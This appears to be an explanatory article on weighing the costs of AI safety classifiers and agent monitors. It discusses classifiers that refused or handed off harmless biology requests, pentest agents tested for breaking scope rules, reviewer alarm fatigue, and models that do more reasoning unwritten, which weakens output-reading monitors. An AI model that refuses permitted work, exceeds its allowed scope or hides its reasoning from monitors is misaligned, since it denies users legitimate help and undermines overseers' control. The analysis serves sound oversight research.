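When choosing between classifiers, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on security requests a weight of 2, compared with 50 for ordinary requests. They consider occasional false alarms on security requests acceptable. If security requests are 4% as common as ordinary ones, all wrongly flagged requests count equally under these weights. If they are more common, refusing a security researcher counts less than refusing another user.

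*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a released product, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that at first passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut these handovers by about 85%, though virology and toxicology remained restricted. The change suggests that Anthropic came to see most of the earlier handovers as unnecessary. Evidence of how they affected researchers is mostly anecdotal, since a count of refusals doesn't measure delayed or abandoned work.

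Sometimes nobody knows whether a refusal was an error. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes a press report that the company could not determine whether the research in several such cases was legitimate. A tester who had to label the request harmful or harmless would be guessing whether the block was correct or a false alarm. Testers could instead ask several experts and report how the cost of the classifier's errors changes with their answers.

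### Classifier errors and the decision to release a model

A developer can also make errors less harmful by changing what happens after a classifier flags a request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned the safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly, and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions. A small group of security specialists got the same model with some safeguards lifted.

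If the older model's answer is worth 80% as much to the user as the newer model's, the user loses only a fifth as much from a false alarm as from a refusal. The cost ratio is then five times as high, so under the threshold rule the classifier should also flag requests that look less suspicious. This assumes that the older model doesn't help attackers. If it helps them somewhat, catching a harmful request prevents less harm.

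Classifiers reduce risk only on the traffic they check. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Those contractors may have made few harmful requests, but testing the classifiers would not have revealed the gap. If 10% of harmful requests take a route that a classifier doesn't cover, and the classifier misses 5% of the rest, the service misses 14.5% of all harmful requests.

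By November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The quoted passage gives no error rates, but the reasoning fits the calculations above. If a more capable model makes each miss ten times as harmful, the developer needs about ten times as many clean tests to keep the possible harm from undetected misses at the same level.

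A ranking of classifiers can't settle whether to release a model, because even the best classifier may not be good enough. The developer has to compare the total harm from releasing the model with the harm from waiting. If a false alarm means that an older model answers the request, pausing the release has the same effect as flagging every request. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, the best classifier misses 5% of those, and false alarms are rare. Pausing is then better only if a miss is at least as bad as about two million false alarms. That is about 200 times the ratio implied by Google's weights at the same base rate. Such a ratio is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but hard to justify for most other misuse.

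## Monitors, whose alarms are worth only what the response achieves

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. Even a correct alarm has no value if the response comes too late or makes no difference.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention as its expected result minus the expected result of letting the agent continue:

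$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *i* is the intervention and *Q* is the expected value of the outcome after subtracting costs. Intervening is better than continuing when *τ* is positive. Many monitors instead estimate the probability that the agent will fail if it continues. That probability helps to predict *Q*<sub>continue</sub>, but it contains no information about what the intervention would achieve.

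Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two cases that have the same risk score, 0.82. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to a stronger model costs 0.05. In Case B, the agent has already done something irreversible that makes the task almost impossible:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the agent continues | 82% | 82% |
| Chance that the stronger model would succeed | 90% | 5% |
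| Value of continuing | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Value of handing off | 0.75 | −0.95 |
| Value of quitting | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to hand off in Case A and quit in Case B, but a rule based only on the risk score has to treat them alike. If the two cases are equally common, the best such rule is to quit in both cases, which has an average value of 0. Choosing correctly in each case would average 0.375.

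Recalibrating the score can't separate cases that have the same score. Two cases at 0.82 might both move to 0.70, but they would still be tied. If a strictly increasing function *T* converts each score to a new one, then *T*(*s*) is above *T*(*t*) exactly when *s* is above *t*, so a threshold of *T*(*t*) on the new scores flags the same cases as a threshold of *t* on the old ones. Calibration does matter when a developer calculates the threshold from error costs.

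### Trying every action from the same point

An ordinary log records only the result of the action someone took. To find out what the alternatives would have achieved, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They replayed each agent to a chosen point and tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to the simulator's built-in expert, and quitting. The agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Success, failure and quitting had the same values as in the example above. Using the expert subtracted 0.05 from that value, and each step subtracted 0.01.

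The researchers then trained simple controllers to choose among the three options using only information available at the point of decision. They tested the controllers on other tasks and measured regret against the best of the three options. Because each option ran only once, luck could affect which came out best. When they repeated the runs five times from 72 of the test points, the best option changed at only 4.2% of them.

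The failure score did reasonably well on ordinary measures, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But a controller that used it had a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for one trained on the results of intervening. Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of this gap. Even with the best thresholds, chosen using the test results, the failure score had a regret of 0.275. A single score trained on the results of intervening had a regret of 0.229 without that unfair advantage.

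Many of the test points resembled Cases A and B. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was the best option in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and higher scores did not separate the two groups. Recalibration didn't help in practice either. Platt scaling, a standard method, cut the calibration error of the agents' self-reported confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even with new thresholds.

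The controllers above differed in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran another comparison in which they kept the inputs and the type of model the same and changed only what the model learned to predict. They did this on the main test and on a second one with decision points spread throughout each task:

| What the model predicts | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
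| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Value of handing off minus value of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of handing off | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Value of handing off and value of continuing, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Changing the training label from failure to the value of handing off reduced regret on the main test from 0.513 to 0.094. This differs in kind from weighting the training cases by cost, because it changes the quantity the model learns to predict.

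*τ* is the value of handing off minus the value of continuing. It wasn't the best target, and it can't show when to quit. If continuing is worth −1 and handing off is worth −0.5, *τ* is +0.5, which favors handing off even though quitting is better than either.

Predicting only the value of handing off worked well here because the expert tended to fail in the same situations as the agent, so a low value also suggested that the agent should quit. But when the researchers stopped the expert after two steps, this score's regret was 0.316, worse than the failure score's 0.232. Predicting both values separately gave a regret of 0.106. These results come from only six runs, but they suggest that a developer should predict the outcome of every available option.

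### Handing tasks to a stronger model

The built-in expert was an unusually good helper. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a closed-loop test on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 took over whenever the controller handed off. The controllers made a decision after every step, so their choices affected what happened next:

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
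| Always continue | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Controller using the failure score | 48.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on the results of intervening | 35.0% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on interventions handed off fewer tasks than the controller using the failure score, and succeeded on more. Its average value was 0.166 higher (95% interval 0.153 to 0.176). Handing off every task led to fewer successes than handing off about a third of them, so choosing the right tasks to hand off mattered more than handing off often.

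But the better controller's average value was only 0.030 above that of quitting every task immediately. If a failure were assumed to be more than about 1.1 times as bad as a success is good, and the controller made the same choices, quitting immediately would be better. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better times.

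### When a better alarm makes little difference

The benefit was smaller on three other benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, training on the results of intervening lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a drop that could be due to chance.

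On the maths problems and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to ask the same model to work out its answer again with a tool. To test whether this weak response was limiting the benefit, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that always gave the correct answer. The advantage of the better controller rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA, so the weak response seems to have been the main limit on the maths problems. In a small ALFWorld trial, asking the same model to rethink its plan was better than letting it continue at no more than one of eight decision points. A developer whose monitor triggers a response this weak would gain more from improving the response than from making the monitor more accurate.

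If the response always works, the probability of failure is enough to decide when to intervene. In the altered maths test, a correct answer was worth 1 from the agent and 0.9 after costs from the intervention, while a wrong answer from the agent was worth −0.5. If the agent's chance of failure is *p*, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5*p*, so it is best to intervene when *p* is above 1/15. The threshold rule derived earlier from a cost matrix has the same form, and it also assumed that every catch was equally useful.

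Trying both continuing and handing off took about twice as long as only letting the agent continue, but a developer may not have to try both everywhere. In a version of ALFWorld with four options, the researchers collected only the quarter of the extra runs where the model's predictions were least certain, and kept 92% of the improvement.

These agents were failing at ordinary tasks, and the method would be harder to apply to deliberate misconduct. A developer would need a simulation in which an agent could safely leak data or damage a server, and would have to estimate the harm that would have followed. Misconduct is also much rarer. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a developer would need about 100,000 actions to find 100 harmful ones. And a miss could be thousands of times as bad as an unnecessary handoff, whereas the worst result in ALFWorld was an unfinished household task.

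If the response to misconduct is to block an action before it runs, and blocking always works, the probability and severity of the harm are enough to decide whether to block it. Predicting the effect of the response matters more when the action may already be complete, or when a person can undo only some kinds of damage.

### How many alarms people can handle

Human reviewers are often part of the response, and they have limited time and attention. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for AI agents that do penetration testing, or trying to break into a client's systems with permission. The monitor checks each action before it runs and rejects any that goes beyond what the client allowed. The agent then has to propose another action, or a person decides.

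The test used 4,897 actions from 100 agent runs on tasks designed to tempt agents to break the rules. Five professional penetration testers labelled every action, judging 7.7% to be violations by majority vote. The test ran eight language models as monitors and varied how much each could read.

They recommend two configurations instead of only the one with the highest F1, because a miss allows a violation while a false alarm takes up a person's time. The table converts their results to numbers per 1,000 actions, of which 77 are violations:

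| Monitor | F1 | Accuracy | Violations caught | False alarms | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, reading the full transcript (highest F1) | 0.656 | 93.0% | 66 | 59 | $6.01 |
| GLM-5.2, reading the request and earlier actions (recommended for low cost) | 0.637 | 92.3% | 67 | 67 | $3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the request (recommended for high stakes) | 0.547 | 88.0% | 73 | 115 | $4.20 |

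A monitor that never raised an alarm would also be 92.3% accurate, so having no monitor would be better than using Opus if accuracy were the measure. F1 also ranks Opus last of the three. But Opus has the lowest error cost of the three if a miss is worse than about nine false alarms. Below that ratio, GLM with the full transcript has the lowest. If a miss were worse than about 180 false alarms, having a person check every action would be better still, assuming that person never made a mistake.

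The cheaper GLM configuration is never the best on errors alone, but the researchers ran each configuration only once, so the difference is too small to be reliable. Compared with the full transcript, it saves $2.79 per 1,000 actions, enough to pay for only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement among the experts, whose average F1 was 0.78 when each was scored against the majority of the other four.

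False alarms would be harder to manage in ordinary use. If one action in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of Opus's alarms would be real. At the test's average of 49 actions per run, reviewers would face about six false alarms per run with Opus and three or four with the cheaper GLM configuration.

People may stop reading alarms carefully long before that point. Caldwell and colleagues cite evidence that users click through most security warnings, and describe people approving agents' requests without understanding them. Even a small lapse in attention could reverse the ranking of Opus, which catches 94% of violations, and the cheaper GLM configuration, which catches 87%. If Opus's extra alarms led reviewers to approve more than about 7% of the violations it flagged, and they made no such mistakes with GLM, GLM would stop more violations.

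A limited number of reviews has a similar effect. As shown earlier, when that number is fixed, the best monitor is the one with the most harmful cases among its highest scores. These monitors give only a yes or no, so a team that can't check every alarm needs another way to choose which ones to review. If it picks alarms at random and can review 130 for every 1,000 actions, it would find about 65 violations with the cheaper GLM configuration and 50 with Opus. The team would catch more with Opus only if it could review more than about 174 alarms per 1,000 actions.

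The team could do better by starting with the alarms where a review would change the outcome most. Suppose one alarm is 90% likely to be real, but the action is complete and nobody can undo it. Another is 10% likely to be real, but the action is still waiting for approval. Someone should review the waiting action first. Investigating the completed one is less urgent, though it may still help prevent a repeat.

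### Catch rates for severe failures

As with safety classifiers, an overall catch rate can hide misses among the worst cases. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) therefore reports a separate catch rate for severe failures. Its models predict whether a simulated robot will fail within about five seconds. The study assigns a cost of 1 to straying from the route, 5 to coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 to a collision. Ordinary logistic regression caught 88.1% of all failures but only 85.1% of the severe ones, which in the main simulation were all near misses.

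Giving severe failures more weight in training raised their catch rate to 98.5% and cut the total cost of missed failures from 1,940 to 313. But the false alarm rate, which that total doesn't reflect, rose from 14.3% to 33.3%. Because most of the simulated driving was uneventful, the change added about 32 false alarms for every 5 units of cost it saved, where 5 is the cost assigned to missing one near miss. The change is therefore an improvement only if missing a near miss is worse than about 32 false alarms.

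Ferzana also tried weights that increased with the robot's speed, its closeness to obstacles and the uncertainty of its sensors. The catch rate for severe failures rose again, to 99.8%, but the false alarm rate reached 49.9%. When Ferzana set both weighted models to a false alarm rate of about 33%, they caught almost the same share of severe failures, 98.6% and 98.4%. Most of the extra catches had come from flagging more cases, which a developer could do by lowering the threshold.

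The main simulation had no collisions, so Ferzana built a harder one in which 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. There the ordinary model caught 85.0% of the cases that preceded a collision but only 66.7% of all severe failures, which included near misses. Reporting only the combined figure would have understated how well it warned of collisions. The model with the most elaborate weights caught 98.4% of the collision cases but also flagged 79.9% of harmless ones, a false alarm rate at which few people would keep responding.

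### How laboratories test monitors in use

The value of catching a problem also depends on when the alarm arrives. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI's monitor for those agents in March 2026 reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. The layered system that OpenAI described in October is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

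A monitor that raises alarms earlier can prevent more harm than one that catches more harmful actions. Suppose all harmful actions are equally bad. One monitor catches 90% of them after the session, when people can undo only a fifth of the harm, so it prevents 18% of the total. Another catches only 60%, but it does so before the actions run, and people respond correctly to 95% of its alarms, so it prevents 57%.

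OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents help testers estimate an alarm's value, because they know what happened next and can check whether a response would have come in time. But these records leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Auditing ordinary traffic can reveal some of those and give an estimate of the false alarm rate.

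Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how well a company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions. Because this includes intervention, it reflects the value of an alarm better than a catch rate does. To measure that value, a company would also have to record how long people took to respond and how much harm they prevented.

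Other tests concern detection alone. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check specific claims about the companies' monitors, such as that they cover every internal use of AI or that they would detect a rogue deployment inside the company. They deliberately leave out sandboxes and the blocking of actions. Passing such tests would support the claim that someone would notice an incident, but not that they could stop it.

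A monitor's error rates can also go out of date when a company releases a new model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which could weaken monitors that read their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now prioritizes safety work that could be useful within 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activations. AISI warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A company that publishes a monitor's error rates should therefore name the model it was watching, and retest the monitor before using it on a new model.
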